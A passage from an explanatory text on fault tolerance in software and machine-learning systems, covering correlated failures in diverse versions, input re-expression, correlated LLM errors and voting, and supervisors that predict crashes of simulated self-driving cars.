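The squared mean is the estimate if failures are independent. The variance is above zero unless every input is equally hard, so the true probability is nearly always higher.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with *θ* = 0.5, and that *θ* = 0.001 for the rest.

| Inputs | One version fails | Two versions both fail | At least two of three versions fail |
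|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (1%) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Other (99%) | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| All | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| All, if failures were independent | 0.006 | 0.000036 | 0.00011 |

The two versions fail together about 70 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If one version has failed, the other has a 42% chance of failing too. A majority vote of three versions lowers the failure rate only from 0.6% to 0.5%, because nearly all the failures are on hard inputs, where each version fails half the time. If *θ* were 0.8 on the hard inputs, the majority would be wrong on about 90% of them, so voting would make failures on those inputs more common.

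Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods and may find different inputs hard. If *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ are the failure probabilities for methods A and B, then

*P*(both fail) = (mean of *θ*ᴬ) × (mean of *θ*ᴮ) + covariance of *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. In the example above, if method B has trouble with a different 1% of inputs, the probability that both fail is about 0.000011, less than a third of the estimate that assumes independence. The bank's comparison of digits with words benefits from this effect. A 7 with a short top stroke is hard for any digit reader, including a second one from another supplier, but it doesn't make the written words harder to read.

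A second flight plan program might not have helped if its developers had used the same design document and overlooked the same passage. Frequentis Comsoft said this part of the program was more complex than expected, so another team might well have struggled with it too. But the 2018 version also lacked the correct search logic, and its extra check was enough to keep the system running.

### Changing the input instead of the program

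A second program is expensive. In 1988 Ammann and Knight proposed a cheaper method called data diversity, which keeps the same program but changes the input. If the output fails a check, the program runs again on the input re-expressed in another form that should lead to the same answer. Alternatively, several copies of the program can each process a different form of the input and vote on the result.

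A re-expression leaves the failure region only if it changes whatever triggers the fault. In the Pentium, certain bit patterns in the divisor could trigger the division fault. Programmers protected their software from faulty chips by multiplying both numbers in a division by 15/16, which keeps the quotient the same but changes the divisor's bits enough to avoid those patterns. Multiplying both numbers by 2 would not have helped, because it leaves the patterns unchanged.

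The restarts at NATS were bound to fail because they gave the software the same flight plan. Changing the cruising altitude would not have helped either. But the airline's list already gave some points over Canada and the Atlantic as coordinates, and if it had given Devils Lake as coordinates too, the search for DVL would have found nothing. The software would then have tried the next waypoint, LGL in northern France, which the airline had listed in the right place, and would probably have extracted a sensible route.

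Engineers who don't know the trigger can only make small changes to the input. Whether this works depends on the size of the failure region. Suppose a program fails for temperatures between 20.00 and 20.02 degrees. If the sensor is accurate only to half a degree, a random shift of up to half a degree does no harm, and a single shift has about a 98% chance of avoiding the failure. But if the program fails for every temperature above 20 degrees, no permitted shift will move a reading of 30 out of the failure region. Ammann and Knight tried the method on faulty versions from the Knight and Leveson experiment by moving the radar points slightly, and the results varied greatly from fault to fault.

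### Altered copies in learned systems

The same idea is common in machine learning, where it is called test-time augmentation. The model makes predictions for several altered copies of an input, and the system averages them or takes a vote. The bank could, for example, shift or tilt each digit slightly in five different ways. This helps when the model misreads the original image only because of how the digit is positioned, as when it mistakes a smudge for a stroke at one angle but not at others.

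Tilting the image won't help much with the £710 cheque, because every tilted copy still has a short top stroke. The system will probably misread all the copies in the same way, and the matching answers will make it look more reliable than it is.

Suppose instead that someone has deliberately changed an image to fool the model. If the changed image lies just beyond the boundary between correct and wrong outputs, and the boundary is nearly flat, random noise will push almost half of the copies back to the correct side. The vote may still be wrong, but a nearly even split is a good reason to ask a clerk. A forger who knows about the copies can make a larger change.

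A system can ask a language model the same question several times and take the majority answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the wrong one 30% of the time. The majority of 15 independent attempts will be wrong 5% of the time. But if the model is wrong 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong 79% of the time. Repetition reduces random errors and makes the model's usual answer more consistent, whether or not that answer is correct. Rewording the question may help if the wording caused the error, but not if the model has learned the wrong fact.

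### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using models from different companies is a form of design diversity. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much diversity this provides. They used data from two public leaderboards. On HELM, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and on Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered about 12,000. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

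On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies had not announced any connection between them.

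Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions. A good multiple-choice question has at least one tempting wrong answer, which people who don't know the right one would also choose more often than chance. Some official answers are also wrong. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the collection behind the HELM figures, contain some kind of error. When the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same mistake. This could partly explain why the best models seem to agree most, because faulty questions make up a larger share of the few answers they have marked wrong.

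*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on a more difficult version of the same collection, and all of them got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If their errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no such questions, even if every model had been wrong 70% of the time. But the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer varied by question, from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%.

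### What this means for voting

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting directly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse because weaker models could outvote the best one, and their errors did not cancel out.

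A developer who cannot tell which model is best might still prefer a vote, since picking one model at random could be worse. Here, however, the benchmark identifies the best model. A vote weighted toward the more accurate models might also have done better than a simple majority.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* takes this as a sign that the models collectively "know" the answers, but it is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses on a four-option question would include the correct answer 98.7% of the time.

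### One model checking another

A system can also use a second model as a checker rather than a voter, and send the question to a person when the two disagree. Suppose a model answers 10,000 four-option questions and gets 500 wrong. If the checker gets 5% of those 500 wrong and picks its wrong answers at random, it will agree with about 8 of the errors. But if those questions are also hard for the checker, it might get 40% of them wrong and pick the same wrong answer as the first model 60% of the time, as on HELM. It would then agree with 120 of the errors, and the share of mispredictions that the guard stops (*c* in the notation used for the cheque system) would fall from 98% to 76%.

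The 40% is invented, and a developer would have to measure the real rate. It can't be taken from Kim and colleagues' figures, which cover only questions that both models got wrong and so don't show how often the checker fails when the first model does. A checker can therefore be useful even if it often agrees with the first model when both are wrong. If it were wrong on only 2% of the first model's errors, it would catch at least 98% of them, even if its wrong answers always matched the first model's.

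Shared errors also distort tests that use one model to grade others. Kim and colleagues used a strong model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key, and compared its grades with the true ones. The judge scored models weaker than itself too high, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company. The judge scored models stronger than itself too low, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. A developer can estimate the size of this error by having people grade a sample of the answers.

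A checker is more useful if it has information that the first model did not use. For a question about Colombian law, it could look up the relevant statute instead of answering from memory. If both models learned the same repealed law, their answers will agree, but checking the current text will show that both are wrong.

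## Simulated self-driving cars: supervisors that predict the model's mistakes

A second model can be a weak check on the first, because models tend to make the same mistakes. A supervisor instead monitors a model in use and estimates how likely its current output is to be wrong, without having to find the right answer itself. Researchers have tested many supervisors on simulated self-driving cars, because they can let a simulated car crash hundreds of times and study the seconds before each crash.

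### Score, threshold and fallback

*Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) describes a supervisor as a component that detects untrustworthy predictions and starts a procedure to bring the system to a safe state. For every input, the supervisor computes a score that should be high when the model is likely to be wrong. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the model's output and uses a fallback, such as slowing the car or asking a person. The bank could similarly send a cheque to a clerk whenever its digit reader's confidence in any digit is below 95%.

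Engineers have plenty of ordinary inputs but few recorded failures, so they often set the threshold from ordinary inputs alone. They might choose the score that only 1% of those inputs exceed, which limits false alarms. But the number of mistakes the supervisor catches depends on how high the mistakes score, which engineers can't learn from ordinary inputs.

### How SelfOracle scores a camera image

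Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a supervisor called SelfOracle for cars that steer by camera. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. If engineers train it only on pictures of sunny roads, it should rebuild a sunny road well and a snowy one badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original and the copy:

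*e* = (1/*n*) × sum of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² over all *n* values in the image

Here *x*ᵢ is a value in the original image and *x*′ᵢ is the corresponding value in the copy. SelfOracle averages the errors of the last few frames so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. In one example, the fitted curve had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error was 15/392, or about 0.038. On that curve, 5% of normal images have an error above 0.056, and 1% above 0.065. An engineer who accepts more false alarms can pick the lower threshold.

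The test used three published steering networks, which learn to imitate a human driver, and three tracks in a simulator made by the online education company Udacity. The cars drove at up to 30 mph. The researchers trained the networks in the simulator's normal conditions and then added darkness, rain, snow and fog, whose intensity rose and fell over 60 seconds. They ran 72 simulations of two laps each and recorded every time a car hit something or left the road. To predict one of these failures, SelfOracle had to raise an alarm within a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before it happened.

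### What SelfOracle caught

The table shows the results for one of the two best versions of the autoencoder. The false alarm rates are shares of the three-second windows that did not precede a crash.

| Intended false alarm rate | Crashes predicted | False alarms in normal driving | False alarms in altered conditions | Share of alarms in altered conditions that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
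| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1%, but the detailed results give 4.6% at that threshold. If 4.6% of three-second windows contain a false alarm, the car raises one about every minute in good weather. At the stricter threshold, it raises a false alarm about every 25 minutes but misses nearly half the crashes.

A supervisor can score images well and still miss most crashes if its threshold is badly placed. One version of SelfOracle, which predicted each image from the images before it, did slightly better than the others on a measure that compares scores across all possible thresholds. But with the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it raised none in normal driving and predicted only 10% of the crashes, because the threshold, which was set using a fitted curve, was too high.

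SelfOracle's warnings were almost as accurate six seconds before a crash as they were closer to it. This surprised Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, who suggest that the weather on the tracks was already quite bad by then. The tool may therefore have detected the weather rather than the approaching crash. The researchers also computed the alarms from recordings, so the car never responded to them. The 77% is the share of crashes that came with a warning, and nobody knows how many of those crashes the car could have avoided.

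### Scores from inside the network

SelfOracle checks only the camera images, so it can't detect a badly trained steering network on a sunny day. Other scores use the network's own calculations.

The simplest is softmax confidence. A classifier computes a number *z* for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all classes *j*

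Suppose the digit reader computes 6 for the digit 1, 3 for the digit 7 and 0 for each of the other eight. Its confidence in the 1 is then 403/432, or about 93%. This confidence can be misleading because the shares only compare the classes with one another. A photograph of a cat also gets ten numbers, and if one is much larger than the rest, the reader gives that digit a high confidence. A steering network usually outputs a single angle, so it has no softmax confidence.

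Dropout sampling works for both kinds of network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but if they leave it on and run the same image through the network 32 times, they get 32 slightly different angles. The spread of these angles is the score.

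An ensemble gets its spread from separate networks, which engineers train on the same data from different random starting weights. For *N* networks with outputs *y*₁ to *y*ₙ and average *ȳ*, the score is the variance:

variance = (1/*N*) × sum of (*y*ₙ − *ȳ*)²

Suppose five networks process an image of a sunny bend and output steering angles of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees. The average is 5 and the variance is 0.4. In snow, they output −6, 2, 5, 9 and 15 degrees. The average is still 5, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases, but the variance rises to 49.2.

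Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. DeepRoad, an earlier tool, reduces each image to three numbers and computes its average distance from the nearest training images. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues wrote their own version because DeepRoad's code was not public. Their version predicted 33% of the crashes at the 5% threshold. It was slow because it had to compare each new image with thousands of stored ones, which an autoencoder does not need to do.

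*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) uses attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. The tool adds random noise to several copies of an image, computes the gradient of the angle with respect to each pixel in every copy, and averages the gradients. In normal driving, the most influential pixels follow the edges of the lane, but in one example from a few seconds before a crash, many of them were in the background. The tool turns the map into a score by taking its average brightness, measuring how much it changes from one frame to the next, or running an autoencoder on it.

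Stocco and colleagues report that ThirdEye, which uses saliency maps, predicted up to 98% of failures, as much as three seconds ahead. The earlier *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a second network that learns to predict the driving network's steering error. The second network did better with saliency maps than with camera images.

### The scores compared on the same failures

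*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares dropout sampling and ensembles with the two older tools on 265 failures in the Udacity simulator. Some failures happened in severe weather, some in milder weather, and the rest in normal sunny conditions to steering networks with planted defects. The table gives averages over these three groups and over warning times of one to three seconds.

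| Supervisor | Failures predicted | Share of alarms that were real | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 96% | 79% | Under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Dropout sampling, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | About 100 times as long as an ensemble |

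SelfOracle predicted 95% of the failures in severe weather but only 57% of those with defective networks, where the images looked normal. ThirdEye predicted 95% of the defective-network failures, and the five-network ensemble predicted 92%. These results support the case for looking inside the network. All the methods did worse when they had to predict failures further ahead. The largest ensemble predicted every failure one second ahead but only 84% three seconds ahead.

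The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. Grewal and colleagues gave each supervisor the threshold that worked best for it in the experiment, which a developer with a new car wouldn't know. They also changed how they divided the recordings into windows, and acknowledge that this altered the results for the older tools. Since a change in scoring can alter the results, small differences between supervisors mean little.

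The ensemble succeeded with defective networks, but the networks that disagreed were apparently not the ones that drove off the road. The recordings came from earlier studies, while Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the ensembles and kept only those that drove well. These new networks may have disagreed because the view from a car already drifting out of its lane was unusual. That would still be a useful warning, but it would not show that a defective network's mistakes can be detected from the network itself.

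### How many inputs to accept

Weiss and Tonella tested supervisors on four classification datasets. According to Grewal and colleagues, supervision made the classifiers more accurate. But a supervisor can easily raise accuracy on the inputs it accepts by rejecting all but the easiest, so a fair comparison also has to count how many it accepts.

Suppose the bank's digit reader processes 100,000 inputs and gets 1% of them wrong. Its supervisor catches 80% of the 1,000 mispredictions and raises a false alarm on 5% of the 99,000 correct outputs. It therefore misses 200 errors and raises 4,950 false alarms. Of the 5,750 alarms, 800 are real, or about 14%. The system accepts the remaining 94,250 inputs, and its accuracy on them is 99.79%, compared with 99% without a supervisor.

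In general, if *p* is the share of wrong outputs, *c* the share of these that the supervisor catches and *a* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

accuracy on accepted inputs = (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) / (1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*a*)

Moving the threshold changes *c* and *a* together. The next table shows how they change, assuming the scores of correct and wrong outputs follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold reproduces the example's figures.

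| False alarm rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Inputs accepted | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 273 | 727 | 99 | 99.6% | 99.27% |
| 1% | 564 | 436 | 990 | 98.4% | 99.56% |
| 5% | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 94.3% | 99.79% |
| 20% | 950 | 50 | 19,800 | 79.3% | 99.94% |

The higher the false alarm rate, the more false alarms it takes to catch each further error. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% catches 236 more errors but adds 3,960 false alarms, or about 17 per error. Raising it from 5% to 20% catches only 150 more errors and adds 99 false alarms for each. If a clerk's check costs 50p, the second increase is worthwhile only if a misread digit costs the bank more than about £50.

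If the supervisor stays the same, a smaller share of its alarms are real as the model improves. If the digit reader improves until only 0.1% of its outputs are wrong, the 100,000 inputs produce 80 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. The same arithmetic applies to the 96% that Grewal and colleagues found for their largest ensemble. Their recordings contained 265 failures in a small number of laps. A car on the road fails far less often, so most of its alarms will be false unless the false alarm rate is also far lower.

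### When stopping is dangerous

An alarm helps only if the fallback is safer than the model's output. The bank has an easy fallback, because a clerk can read the cheque later. NATS's flight plan software could stop without putting aircraft at risk because controllers had a reserve of stored plans. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a worse crash than the one the supervisor predicted.

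The right fallback therefore depends on how often the alarms are false. In the example with 100,000 inputs, the fallback runs for 800 real alarms and 4,950 false ones. It does more good than harm only if the harm it prevents in a real alarm is more than six times the harm it causes in a false one. Slowing down a little will often meet that condition, while an emergency stop in fast traffic may not. A car could respond in stages, slowing slightly when the score first rises and braking harder if it keeps rising.

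The warning also has to come early enough for gentle braking. If a car is travelling at speed *v* and the warning comes *t* seconds before it would leave the road, it has a distance of *vt* in which to stop. Braking at a constant rate *b* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), so the car needs

*b* ≥ *v*/(2*t*)

With three seconds' warning at 30 mph, the car would need to brake at 2.2 m/s², which passengers would find fairly mild. Grewal and colleagues also cite earlier work in the simulator that found three seconds sufficient at this speed. With the same warning at 65 mph, the car would need to brake at 4.8 m/s², which is hard braking and would endanger the traffic behind.

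A fallback should also depend as little as possible on the component that the supervisor has just flagged as unreliable. If snow causes errors in the network that reads the camera images, the same network can't safely steer the car to the hard shoulder. The car could instead slow down along the path it planned before the score rose, while radar checks for obstacles ahead.

In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but then pulled over to clear the lane and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually safer than standing in traffic, but according to Cruise's recall report, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. This error led it to choose the wrong fallback.

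Asking a person is another option, but the person needs time to understand the situation. The operator in Tempe looked up only about a second before the impact. Waymo's remote agent had the simpler task of answering a question about a school bus and still got it wrong. People also stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false, so a supervisor that raises a false alarm every minute may leave the driver less alert to real ones.

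In the cheque notation, *c* should also account for fallbacks that fail. If the supervisor catches 80% of mispredictions but the fallback works only 90% of the time, the guard stops 72% of them, so *c* should be 0.72. In the example, 280 failures would remain instead of 200. The Waymo car that entered the flooded road in San Antonio had this kind of failure. It detected the water and slowed down but didn't stop.

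### Mistakes that score low

Probably none of the scores described here would flag the misread £710 cheque. A 7 with a very short top stroke looks like an ordinary 1, so the reader's softmax confidence is high. Dropout hardly changes the answer. Ensemble members agree because they learned from the same pictures. The image also lies close to many 1s in the training data.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting wrong outputs. Guérin and colleagues argued in 2023 that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal for a supervisor, and that researchers should measure how many wrong outputs it rejects. In their experiments, very good results at spotting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety. Similarly, when SelfOracle was tested in altered conditions, 72% of its alarms were not followed by a crash within the set time, so the steering networks often handled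 images that the autoencoder flagged as unfamiliar.

One argument for such detectors is that a car should slow down in unfamiliar conditions even if it is still steering correctly, because nobody has tested it there. This argument is good for heavy snow but weaker for mild differences, such as a new road surface, because almost every journey includes something that the training data lacked. It also does not cover a defective network on a familiar road.

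A supervisor that is itself a learned model has its own failure region. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues point out that the supervisor and the car may generalise differently. The supervisor raises false alarms if its autoencoder handles light rain worse than the steering network does, and it gives no warning when the car leaves the road if its autoencoder handles fog better. The second problem may explain why one version of SelfOracle predicted only 4% of the crashes at the 5% threshold and none at the 1% threshold. Its convolutional autoencoder, which processes an image in small patches, may have reconstructed images of rain and snow nearly as well as images of sunshine.

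Measuring a supervisor's failure region requires many mispredictions by the model. If the supervisor catches 80% of 500 independent mispredictions, the tester knows its true detection rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. A simulator can produce 500 crashes in a few days, while a fleet that has one serious failure per million miles would need to drive 500 million miles. However, the simulated failures come from weather and defects that the testers chose.

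### What software architects use

Most of this research concerns the score for a single input. In *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems*, Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021) studied what companies do in practice. In October 2020 they interviewed five experienced software architects at Finnish companies for about two hours each. The architects' past projects included systems for banks, media companies and telecommunications firms.

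| Guard | Experience of the five architects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on inputs | Rarely used | The limits may rest on wrong assumptions |
| Check for unfamiliar inputs | One had used it | Hard to tell when a new input is a problem |
| Tracking inputs as a group over time | All five brought it up | Does not stop single errors |
| Fixed limits on outputs | More useful than limits on inputs | Too many limits suppress correct but unexpected results |
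| Watching activity inside the network | One had used something similar | Takes a lot of work |
| Default output | One had used it | Cruder than a good prediction |

The most popular guards were simple, such as upper and lower limits on the prices a model can set, or a check that a system never puts two passengers in the same seat. A recommendation service can show its most popular items when the model gives no acceptable answer, so that the front page isn't empty. The architects also tracked outputs as a group. If a model that used to approve half of all loan applications suddenly approves all of them, something has probably gone wrong, even if no single approval looks strange.

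Tracking groups of inputs or outputs suits a company worried mainly that its customers will slowly change. It would be little help to a car, which can crash because of a few seconds of wrong outputs. Fixed limits can work there, as in an electric vehicle mentioned by Myllyaho and colleagues, whose software caps the speed and steering angle whatever the learned controller outputs. But a limit catches only outputs that are wrong in every situation, so it would allow a moderate left turn even if the road bends to the right.

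The architects liked the idea of a second model that predicts when the first is wrong, but they noted that it needs examples of known errors to learn from, and that developers might have to break the first model on purpose to get them. Researchers do this in a simulator with planted defects and bad weather. SelfOracle doesn't need examples of errors because it learns only from normal driving, but it therefore can't distinguish the unfamiliar images that lead to errors from those that don't.

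The interviews suggest several reasons why companies used so few guards. Companies had no established methods for building and maintaining complete products with learned components, so each team invented its own. Many data scientists came from universities and had little experience of routine software testing, while software engineers often felt unable to work on the model. Customers rarely asked for fault tolerance, and some were put off when a supplier raised it early in the design. Some developers checked only once that a model's outputs were right.

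Interviews with five people from one country can't show how common these problems were, and they took place before companies began to build products on large language models. The study recorded what the architects found useful but didn't measure how many errors each guard stopped, so it is better evidence of attitudes in 2020 than of which guard works best.

Myllyaho and colleagues conclude that learned models are faulty "by paradigm" rather than by design, because learning is statistical. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) give three more exact reasons why errors remain. The type of model may be unable to represent the correct rule. The training data are only a sample, so even the model that fits them best may be wrong on other data. The training procedure may also stop before it finds that model. More data reduces the second kind of error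 but not the first, and longer training may reduce only the third.

This supports the view that better training alone won't remove every misprediction. But calling all models faulty "by paradigm" can also become an excuse for overlooking avoidable mistakes, such as collecting too few short-topped 7s. The phrase is more useful as a reason to plan the guard and the fallback at the start of a project, when the architects said customers least wanted to discuss them.

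A supervisor that watches only the model also can't catch faults in the software around it. The interviews included a platform where an indexing mistake gave every user the predictions meant for the previous user. The model's outputs were correct, so such a supervisor would have raised no alarm.
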